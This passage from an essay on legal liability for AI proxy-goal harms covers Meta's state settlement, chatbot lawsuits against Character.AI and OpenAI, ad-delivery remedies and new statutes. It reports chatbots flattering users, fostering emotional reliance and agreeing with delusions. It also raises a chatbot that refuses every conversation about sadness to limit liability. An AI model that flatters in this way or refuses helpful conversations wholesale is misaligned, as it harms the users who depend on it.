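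The objection is especially strong for engagement optimisation. To run its business, a platform has to measure clicks and viewing time, but not loneliness or lost sleep. Fear of liability could therefore leave it with excellent data on the proxy and almost none on how the product affects its users.

### Legal exposure is another proxy

Liability is meant to make companies reduce harm, but companies see only the cost of claims on their accounts. That cost is a measurable proxy for harm, and a company can lower it without reducing the harm itself. Weil acknowledged a version of this in a reply to readers, calling it a "potential Goodhart problem", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Weil worried that developers would eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the risk of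 a catastrophe.

Suppose the hypothetical platform could spend $1 million on warnings and better legal terms that cut the share of victims who recover damages from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would save it $3 million in damages but prevent no injuries. Giving up the ranking target would prevent all 10,000 injuries but leave the platform $44 million worse off.

Some measures that reduce legal exposure also protect people. A working age gate keeps children away from a chatbot that might harm them, but it also removes the plaintiffs juries are most likely to sympathise with, so the company has less reason to improve the chatbot for adults. A disclaimer may persuade a few users to check an answer, but it doesn't make the model guess less often. Cutting back internal research doesn't make the product safer and may hide evidence that would have prompted a change.

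Courts can make it less rewarding for developers to reduce successful claims without reducing harm. Weil would allow the extra punitive damages only where the developer's most cost-effective way to prevent the injury would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts could similarly ask whether a company's precautions for a feed would reduce depression among all its users or only the number who could win in court. The European rule that warnings cannot excuse a defective product has a similar effect. These approaches would help, but judges would need to know a lot about the harm to people who never sued.

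### The cost of too much deterrence

Raising damages to make up for missing plaintiffs is risky if courts often blame the wrong cause. Suppose the invented feed had made only 1,000 people depressed, with total harm of $30 million. Depression is common, so 200 plaintiffs might persuade juries, even though many of them would have become ill anyway. With a multiple of 50, the platform would pay $300 million for $30 million of harm. It would then drop the design, even though the design was worth keeping if its $50 million in earnings reflected real benefits.

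Shavell explains that uncertainty can also make companies too careful under a negligence rule, because they take extra precautions in case a court misjudges them. For a chatbot, the easiest precaution is to refuse. A company worried about suits like the Raines' could protect itself by making its model end every conversation about sadness, but many people would then lose conversations they found helpful.

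Excessive liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines after a wave of lawsuits, and Congress set up a no-fault compensation programme in 1986 to keep the rest in business. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has warned that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle AI innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) counters that blocking state rules would replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about small developers is reasonable, since a trial that Meta could afford might bankrupt a start-up that had done nothing wrong.

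Ramakrishnan and Weil also differ over who benefits from AI. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk, so making developers pay should not discourage much valuable activity. Ramakrishnan thinks many benefits go to people who never pay the developer, and that negligence law takes better account of those benefits. A feed's users receive the benefits and suffer much of the harm themselves, so neither description quite fits. If users understood the harm, some would leave, which would give the platform a reason to reduce it even without a lawsuit. The case for liability is strongest where users cannot see how the ranking affects them or find it hard to stop using the feed.

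### What insurers will cover

Many companies pay damages through an insurer, so the insurer's terms affect what liability can achieve. If an insurer could see exactly how careful a company was, it would charge more for a riskier design, and the company would have the same reason to be careful as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer cannot see this, full insurance lets the company take risks at the insurer's expense. An insurer can check a factory for sprinklers far more easily than it can judge the weights in a ranking formula.

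Insurers already avoid covering much of the harm that proxy goals cause. Standard American business liability policies cover bodily injury, and many courts have held that this does not include distress without a physical injury. California prohibits insurance against punitive damages. Since January 2026, the standard policy wording that the data company Verisk drafts for American insurers has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

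Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can cover thousands of drivers because those drivers don't all crash on the same day, but a change to one AI model reaches all its users at once. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) finds that negligence is preferable to strict liability when many people suffer related harms, because strict liability would concentrate the uncertainty on one company.

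An insurance exclusion has opposite effects on large and small companies. Meta would have to pay damages from its own funds, which makes the threat more direct. A small chatbot company might have nothing to pay with, so its victims would go uncompensated and it would have little to lose by taking more risk. Weil proposes requiring developers of advanced AI to carry insurance, with the required coverage increasing with their systems' dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer, which would be more cautious than the developer, before it could train or release a model.

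Compulsory insurance would help when a company cannot pay damages, but not when victims do not sue, because insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out. An insurer would charge the hypothetical platform about $6 million plus the insurer's own costs, although the harm is $300 million. A disclaimer that halved the number of successful claims would earn the platform the same discount as a ranking that halved the number of injuries.

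## What have companies changed after being sued?

Since families and states began suing them, companies whose products compete for attention have paid large settlements, restricted teenagers' access and added new controls, but they have rarely changed what their systems optimise for. The clearest exception came from a housing discrimination case, which led Meta to change how its software chose who saw certain advertisements.

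These responses differ in how much they change the product and for whom. Paying a settlement leaves the product as it was. Limiting access, for example by locking teenagers out at night, reduces the time a feed can affect them. Offering an option, such as a chronological feed, helps the people who choose it. Changing the optimisation target affects everyone who uses the product, including people who never open the settings.

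### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. They had accused it of encouraging compulsive use among teenagers, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Judge Rogers approved the main agreement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

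Under the main agreement, Meta must pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculated these totals from the payments listed in the filed exhibits. The $12.2 billion includes $459 million for separate complaints that Facebook had shared users' information with third parties.

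Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion and its profit about $60.5 billion. The table compares the payments with one year of each.

| Payment | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guaranteed annual instalment | $1.17 billion | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| All guaranteed payments | $12.19 billion | 6.1% | 20% |
| Maximum, if rivals join | $17.21 billion | 8.6% | 28% |

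Meta takes in enough from advertising in less than two days to cover an annual instalment of its settlement with the states. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion. The guaranteed payments to all the states come to about 6 percent of what those four sought.

Total revenue is a slightly unfair comparison, because most of it comes from adults. *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul et al., 2023) estimates that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. One instalment is more than a quarter of that. But Meta owes the same amount however long teenagers spend on its apps, so the payments do not make a more engaging feed any less profitable. Any continuing pressure has to come from the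 new rules and the risk of further lawsuits.

### What Meta has to change

In the participating states and territories, Meta agreed to do the following for under-18s:

- Limit them to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent approves more.
- Block them from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default, and mute most notifications overnight and during school hours.
- Interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use.
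- Hide like counts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Let them choose a feed that isn't personalised, and let them turn off autoplay.

Meta has until late December 2026 to add the interruptions and the alternative feed, and until about the end of February 2027 to make most of the other changes. Nobody yet knows whether they will reduce compulsive use.

The daily limit weakens the incentive to optimise for engagement, because Meta gains nothing from a third hour of scrolling. But Meta can still rank posts to fill the first two hours. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, so Meta has a new reason to promote long videos. The agreement partly addresses this by forbidding Meta to suggest messaging or a long video when a teenager runs out of time.

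The alternative feed shows posts from accounts the teenager follows, in chronological order. Meta must offer this feed when it identifies a new teenage account and every 90 days afterwards, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can require the chronological feed. Teenagers who choose it could spend less time on the platform. When Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved adult users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months, the users spent substantially less time on both platforms. That result helps explain why a company paid by advertisers would keep the personalised feed as the default.

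The agreement leaves that default in place and does not change infinite scroll, an omission Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It also does not require Meta to give engagement less weight when ranking posts. For up to two hours a day, Meta can show a teenager who ignores the reminders a feed ranked exactly as it was before the lawsuit.

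The limits will work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Within a year, it must start checking the ages of all its users in the participating states. A commercial age-checking method may misclassify no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Meta's own methods have looser error targets at first. These targets are unusually precise for a legal settlement, and an outside tester can check whether Meta meets them.

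An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's specific recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. That would make it hard for outside researchers to find out whether the time limits reduced harm or merely moved teenagers to other apps.

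Meta agreed to some measures that a court might have refused to impose. Three weeks earlier, Judge Biedscheid had declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms in the New Mexico case. According to the public radio station KANW (2026), he also concluded that the federal law on children's online privacy prevented him from ordering stricter age checks for young children. A company can waive such objections in a settlement, but is unlikely to do so for the part of its product that earns the most money.

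### Why $5 billion depends on rivals

Biedscheid had also worried that restrictions on one company may send its users to another, and the conditional payments address this problem. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits and age checks, Meta's limits tighten to one hour a day on each app, and its nightly block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if the largest of these rivals also take on comparable payments. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta names those companies as YouTube and TikTok, and urges them to adopt the same measures because teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another."

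Meta would save the $5 billion if its rivals stayed out, but it might lose young users to them. The rivals would have to give up engagement and pay billions to join, so they have a reason to wait until a state sues them. TikTok settled separately with Alabama in September for at least $100 million.

### Supporters and critics

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called Meta's settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that it would force "massive transformations" within months (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said teenagers had been asking for several of these protections for years, including hidden like counts and a way to turn off the algorithmic feed.

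Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents families in the chatbot cases, objected that the agreement relies too much on parents and leaves the default algorithms unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, said it addressed very significant problems without solving them. Calvert reports other criticisms, including that more age checks threaten privacy and that a legislature could not constitutionally have required some of the changes. Some critics also accuse the states and Meta of "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has used a lawsuit to write rules for its competitors.

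A block from midnight to 6 a.m. is a real change for a child who would otherwise be scrolling, and Steyer is right that Meta accepted it under the threat of a large judgment. Jain's objection is also correct, and it matters more for adults and for teenagers whose ages Meta gets wrong, because the limits don't help them. Another supporter, Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. That claim seems too strong, because the agreement states that it sets no standard of care and is not an admission of liability, and Meta can still argue in other cases that Section 230 protects the same features.

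### The confidential settlements

Individual plaintiffs and school districts can still sue Meta, but the companies have kept most of those cases from reaching a jury. The second trial in Los Angeles would have combined the claims of a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said they started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with the younger plaintiff days before the trial and with the older one on 30 October 2026, after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap settled on 2 November. The first school district chosen for a federal trial had already settled with all four companies.

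The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders don't know what the teenagers received or whether any company promised to change a feature. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), Eric Goldman says that settling bellwether cases also deprives lawyers of the data they need to value the remaining cases. A start-up designing a companion app also lacks this data. It can read about Kaley's $6 million, but it can't tell whether the next two teenagers got more or almost nothing, so it can learn little from the settlements about what a similar design might cost.

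A settlement also keeps documents out of open court. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, believes that Snap settled mainly to avoid revealing thousands of them, though she is guessing at its motive. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, thinks the companies settle because they have decent defenses on causation but do not trust juries to accept them.

### Character.AI and OpenAI

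When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline if they mentioned self-harm, and a reminder after an hour of use. In December 2024, days after more families sued in Texas, it described a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. It announced its largest change on 29 October 2025, saying it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November.

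The ban may have protected many children, but it did not require Character.AI to change how the chatbot treats adults. Lonely adults can still use it for as many hours as before.

OpenAI responded faster, announcing parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, and launching them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. In some cases, they also get an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate which users were under 18 so that it could apply stricter settings to them.

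OpenAI also changed the model's behaviour for adults. In October 2025, it said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health professionals to retrain ChatGPT's main model. It estimated that the new version gave about 80 percent fewer undesirable answers in conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company also added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests. This is the closest any of the chatbot companies has come to changing its optimisation target after a lawsuit, because a model that fails such a test has to improve on something other than users' approval. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model named in most of the suits, from ChatGPT. Its stated reason was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

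But OpenAI kept trying to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that in the same month as the safety announcement, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An internal memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can try to increase use while reducing emotional reliance, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful. But the two goals may conflict, and daily use is much easier to measure than emotional reliance.

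### A remedy that reached the algorithm

Meta's housing advertisement case shows how a lawsuit can change what an algorithm does by default. Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, and Facebook then decides which people in that audience see the advertisement. Whenever a space opens in someone's feed, the software holds an automatic auction. In simplified form, each advertisement's score is

score = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

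so an advertisement tends to go to the people whom the system expects to click on it. The predicted click is a proxy for interest in what the advertiser is offering.

In March 2019, Facebook settled with civil rights groups and agreed to stop letting housing, job and credit advertisers target people by age, sex or zip code. Its delivery software could still skew who saw an advertisement. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook delivered the lumber job advertisements to an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, and the supermarket cashier advertisements to an audience that was 85 percent female. The software produced this difference, which the advertisers had not asked for, by predicting who would respond.

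The Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It also agreed to drop a tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce the differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it.

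Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system estimates their mix by sex and by race or ethnicity, and compares it with the mix in the targeted audience. It infers race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and adds statistical noise to protect individuals' privacy. If the two mixes differ, it adjusts the advertisement's bids in later auctions to narrow the gap. For example, if women make up half of the targeted audience but receive 60 percent of the views, the variance is 10 percent.

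In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. The variance had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0 percent when measured by race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance. Meta also said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views rather than people, so showing one woman an advertisement ten times counted the same as showing it once to ten women. The settlement also allowed Meta to meet its targets by reducing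 everyone's access to housing advertisements. Imana and colleagues designed an alternative that performed better on both reach and cost, so these drawbacks were avoidable.

The system kept predicted responses in the auction but added a second goal that could override them. Even so, it went further than anything in the $17 billion settlement, although the penalty was less than Meta earns in a minute. One reason is that the law already prohibited the outcome, and another is that both sides could measure it. The Justice Department could write "no more than 10 percent" into an agreement because Meta could count who had seen each advertisement. Lawyers who want a similar rule for teenagers' feeds would need a comparable measure of depression or compulsive use, and the available ones are much less reliable.

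The remedy was also temporary. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the agreement did not require Meta to keep the system after that. By then the Justice Department had abandoned the disparate impact theory, so a federal lawsuit to restore the system would be unlikely if Meta removed it. The agreement never covered other kinds of advertising. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that its software disproportionately showed Black users advertisements for for-profit colleges.

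### Orders to delete models

More drastically, the FTC can make a company destroy an algorithm. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had allegedly misled users about its facial recognition feature, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on their photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete any algorithms it had built with data collected from children through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

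These orders take away the benefit of breaking the law, much like the disgorgement that Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose, but without requiring anyone to calculate what that benefit was worth. They are poorly suited to harms from proxy goals, because the FTC's complaint was about where the data came from. Under this reasoning, a company that trained a flattering chatbot on lawfully collected ratings would have nothing to delete. If it had collected the ratings unlawfully, it could obtain new ones with proper consent and train another model towards the same target.

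The FTC's December 2023 order against Rite Aid came closer to regulating what a system does. The drugstore chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system often flagged innocent customers, and did so more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid agreed to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. The unfairness was in the system's errors and Rite Aid's failure to check for them. The FTC could in principle apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that harmed users because its developer never tested for sycophancy, though deleting a general-purpose model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive.

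### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

Legislators and journalists were pressing the same companies at the same time, so a change that followed a lawsuit might have happened anyway. Character.AI's ban on teenage conversations is an example. In September 2025, the FTC demanded information from the company about its effects on children. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors on 28 October, the day before Character.AI announced its ban. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. But Garcia's lawsuit had prompted many of those reports, so it may have worked partly by drawing the attention of others who could put pressure on the company.

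OpenAI's parental controls followed the Raines' suit so closely that the suit probably affected at least their timing. But the *New York Times* published a long article about Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued, and the company might have responded to the article alone. In May 2025, months before the suit, it had responded to public ridicule of the sycophantic GPT-4o by promising to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

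Meta's history is similar. In September 2024, it introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' accounts private by default and muted notifications at night. The states had sued almost a year earlier, but a House committee was also due to consider a child safety bill the next day. Steyer gives the trial much of the credit for the 2026 settlement, but also mentions pending legislation in California.

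The evidence that legal action caused the change is stronger for that settlement than for most of the others. The parties had negotiated for more than two years and reached terms only after the trial had begun, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Meta also promised the new protections specifically for the participating states and territories. It could have locked teenagers out at midnight without a court order if it had already wanted to. The causal link is even clearer for the Variance Reduction System, because the Justice Department's settlement required Meta to build it.

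A better test would compare similar companies that faced different risks of being sued. Nobody has been able to do this for social media, but researchers have done it for medicine, where states changed their liability rules at different times. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses between 2003 and 2005. It compared their rates of largely preventable hospital complications, such as infections after surgery, with those in states without caps. Patient safety gradually worsened in the five states after the caps, which suggests that the threat of paying for non-financial harm had been making hospitals more careful.

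Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a less encouraging result in *Defensive Medicine*. Active-duty members of the US military could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, as could service members treated in civilian hospitals. Hospital care for the patients who couldn't sue cost about 5 percent less, and their health was not measurably worse. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide extra care that did little for patients.

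The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they measured different outcomes in different hospitals, and a rise in rare complications might not show up in broader measures of health. Both found that liability changed conduct. Deterrence is easier in medicine, since an injured patient usually knows who provided the treatment and a court can ask other doctors what they would have done. Someone who becomes depressed after years on several apps has neither advantage. The extra tests that doctors order help in court because a lawyer can point to them, and a platform's lawyer can point to a pop-up reminder in the same way, even if the platform still orders posts as it did before.

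## What would a dedicated law add?

A legislature could give a legal claim to someone like the lonely man, who has almost no remedy in an American court for the way his companion chatbot kept him at home. It could also require every developer to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, which a judge deciding one user's lawsuit cannot do. So far, American statutes aimed at these harms mostly protect children, and they regulate how products behave more than what developers optimise them for. Members of Congress have proposed broader laws, but some of their drafts would override state laws.

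### A fixed sum for each violation

Many people harmed by an AI system's proxy goal never sue because their loss is small or hard to value. A statute can set a minimum payment, so a plaintiff who proves a violation doesn't also have to prove what the injury was worth. California did this in SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. Anyone injured by a violation can recover the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

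The law covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It may be unclear which general-purpose assistants fit that description, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

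The lonely man could not collect the $1,000, because SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from expressing sympathy for his reluctance to go out. A fixed sum makes an injury easier to value, but a user can claim it only if a rule was broken.

Where a law sets a rule, fixed damages can be a powerful way to enforce it. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting people's face or fingerprint data, and makes them liable for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over face recognition in photos, and in November 2021 announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited public concern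 and regulatory uncertainty, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason.

Fixed sums can also produce absurd totals. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that every fingerprint scan was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. Illinois amended the law the next year to allow one recovery per person. SB 243 also counts "per violation", so a child who didn't receive 50 required break reminders might be owed $1,000 or $50,000, depending on whether each missing reminder counts as a separate violation.

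### AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Its definition includes software that makes recommendations, so it covers feeds and hiring tools as well as chatbots. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

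The bill would fill several gaps in existing law:

- Harm includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". The stranger whom an AI agent defrauds in Ramakrishnan's example would have a recognised loss, and Allan Brooks would not have to argue that a delusional disorder is a bodily illness.
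- Design includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing. A plaintiff could therefore challenge the source of a model's sycophancy even if it turned out not to be approval ratings.
- Companies could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or rule out a forum for their claims, which would probably defeat many arbitration clauses.
- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer instead.

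Individuals, groups of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties.

The lonely man's case would still be difficult. He would have to show that his chatbot distorted his behaviour in a highly offensive way, and usually that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided this. He would also have to show an injury that resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, because he would be in federal court, where *TransUnion* applies. A person suing over a feed would still face Section 230, because the bill makes no exception to it.

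The bill covers financial injury, so a court could avoid the flood of claims that worried the judges in *Ultramares* only by finding some losses too remote from the developer's conduct. Another objection, raised in the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, is that people could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law. That could be unfair to a company that had followed the rules of the time.

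PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as introduced, with no further progress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The burden of proof

The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect when the incident was the kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. This might help someone whose chatbot assured him that strangers were following him, but it would help a depressed teenager less, because depression ordinarily has other causes.

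A legislature could go further and presume causation, as European law does in some cases, but this could make companies pay for illness they did not cause. Suppose 10 in every 100 teenagers would become depressed anyway, and a feed raises the number to 12. If nobody can tell which two the feed affected, the chance that it caused any one teenager's depression is

(12 − 10) / 12 = 1/6

On these figures alone, none of the 12 could show that the feed was more likely than not the cause, so the company would pay nothing. If the law presumed causation and the company could not rebut the presumption, it would have to pay all 12, or six times the harm it did.

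A statute could instead award each of the 12 a sixth of their damages, so that the total equals the harm. The California Supreme Court used a related idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug could not tell which company had made it, so the court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This would be difficult to apply to feeds because researchers do not agree on the 10 and the 12.

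### California's new rules for children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on 10 September 2026, including one on chatbots and one on addictive feeds, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the chatbot law, SB 1119, which is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

From July 2027, companies that let under-18s use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest or using disproportionate flattery. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot cannot draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

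An earlier draft came closer to regulating the proxy goal. It prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses and defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final version refers only to "excessive praise or flattery". A parent can prove flattery from a transcript, but may need a company's internal documents to prove what it was optimising for. However, a chatbot that agrees with a paranoid teenager without praising them may not break the flattery rule.

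Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child can also sue for actual damages, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial losses must exceed $1,000. This would help the child in Ramakrishnan's other example, whom a chatbot drew into sexualised conversation, because the child need not have been in physical danger. There is no fixed minimum payment, unlike in SB 243, and lawmakers dropped the punitive damages allowed in the earlier draft.

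SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, and the new rules on how chatbots treat children start on 1 July, so the text appears to leave a six-month gap in 2027 between the old duties and the new rules.

The other law, AB 1709, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires social media companies either to stop offering addictive features to under-16s or to keep them off their platforms. These features include infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, so the law affects ranking, which Judge Biedscheid declined to change in New Mexico. But it appears to treat a feed ranked by what teenagers say they value the same way as one ranked by predicted replies. If so, companies would have no reason to look for a better target for this age group.

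Meta, Google and TikTok sued to block AB 1709 in early November. Meta argues that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", according to *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often criticizes large technology companies, also opposed the bill. Its *Request for veto* (2026) argued that a "stripped-down version of social media" would burden young people's right to speak and to find information.

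An earlier California law on addictive feeds, SB 976, has done fairly well in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it take effect during the litigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). The court blocked a default setting that hid like counts. In August 2026, a federal trial judge rejected similar arguments from the same three companies and ruled that the addictive design of their feeds was not protected speech, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. EPIC is not neutral, because it filed a brief supporting the state. That same month, Biedscheid took nearly the opposite view about ordering changes to Meta's algorithms, so AB 1709's prospects are uncertain. SB 1119's rule on flattery may be harder to defend against a challenge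 because it governs what a chatbot writes.

### Records and audits

Liability can discourage a company from studying the harm it causes, but a statute can require it to. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children can use, a company covered by SB 1119 must assess and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks to them, including severe psychological harm and unlawful discrimination. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably count as a substantial modification.

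Independent audits begin by 2029 and normally recur every two years. Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, but the public gets only a high-level summary. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause and must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many makers of companion chatbots.

These auditors will check whether a company has followed the act's rules, but not whether its training target serves users. An audit of the target would require the company to state which metric its system optimises and which outcome that metric stands in for, then measure both in a sample of users. The study of the health-cost algorithm shows that this can be practical.

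A bias audit can be worse than no audit if it measures the wrong thing. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, which compare how often the tools select people of different races and sexes. The health-cost algorithm would have passed the same comparison, since it selected Black patients more often than white ones. Compliance has also been poor. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, although some of the others may not have used a tool the law covered.

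Colorado tried a broader approach to discrimination. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and other services. Deployers also had to assess their systems' effects. The law would have applied directly to the maker of a program like the health-cost algorithm, whereas federal civil rights law usually does not. But only the state's attorney general could have enforced it, so a patient could not have sued.

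The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when software influences a decision, explaining unfavourable results and offering human review. An explanation might have helped Derek Mobley understand his rejections, but it would have been less useful to the hospital's patients, because "your predicted costs were too low" sounds reasonable to someone who cannot see other patients' records.

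| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Who can sue | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Users of companion chatbots | Anyone with an injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| SB 1119 (California) | Under-18s using companion chatbots | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Penalties up to $15,000 per child, or actual damages |
| Colorado's 2026 law | People facing important decisions that software influences | State attorney general | Civil penalties |
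| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Anyone an AI system harms | Individuals, groups, state and federal attorneys general | Damages, plus penalties in federal government suits |

### A duty of loyalty

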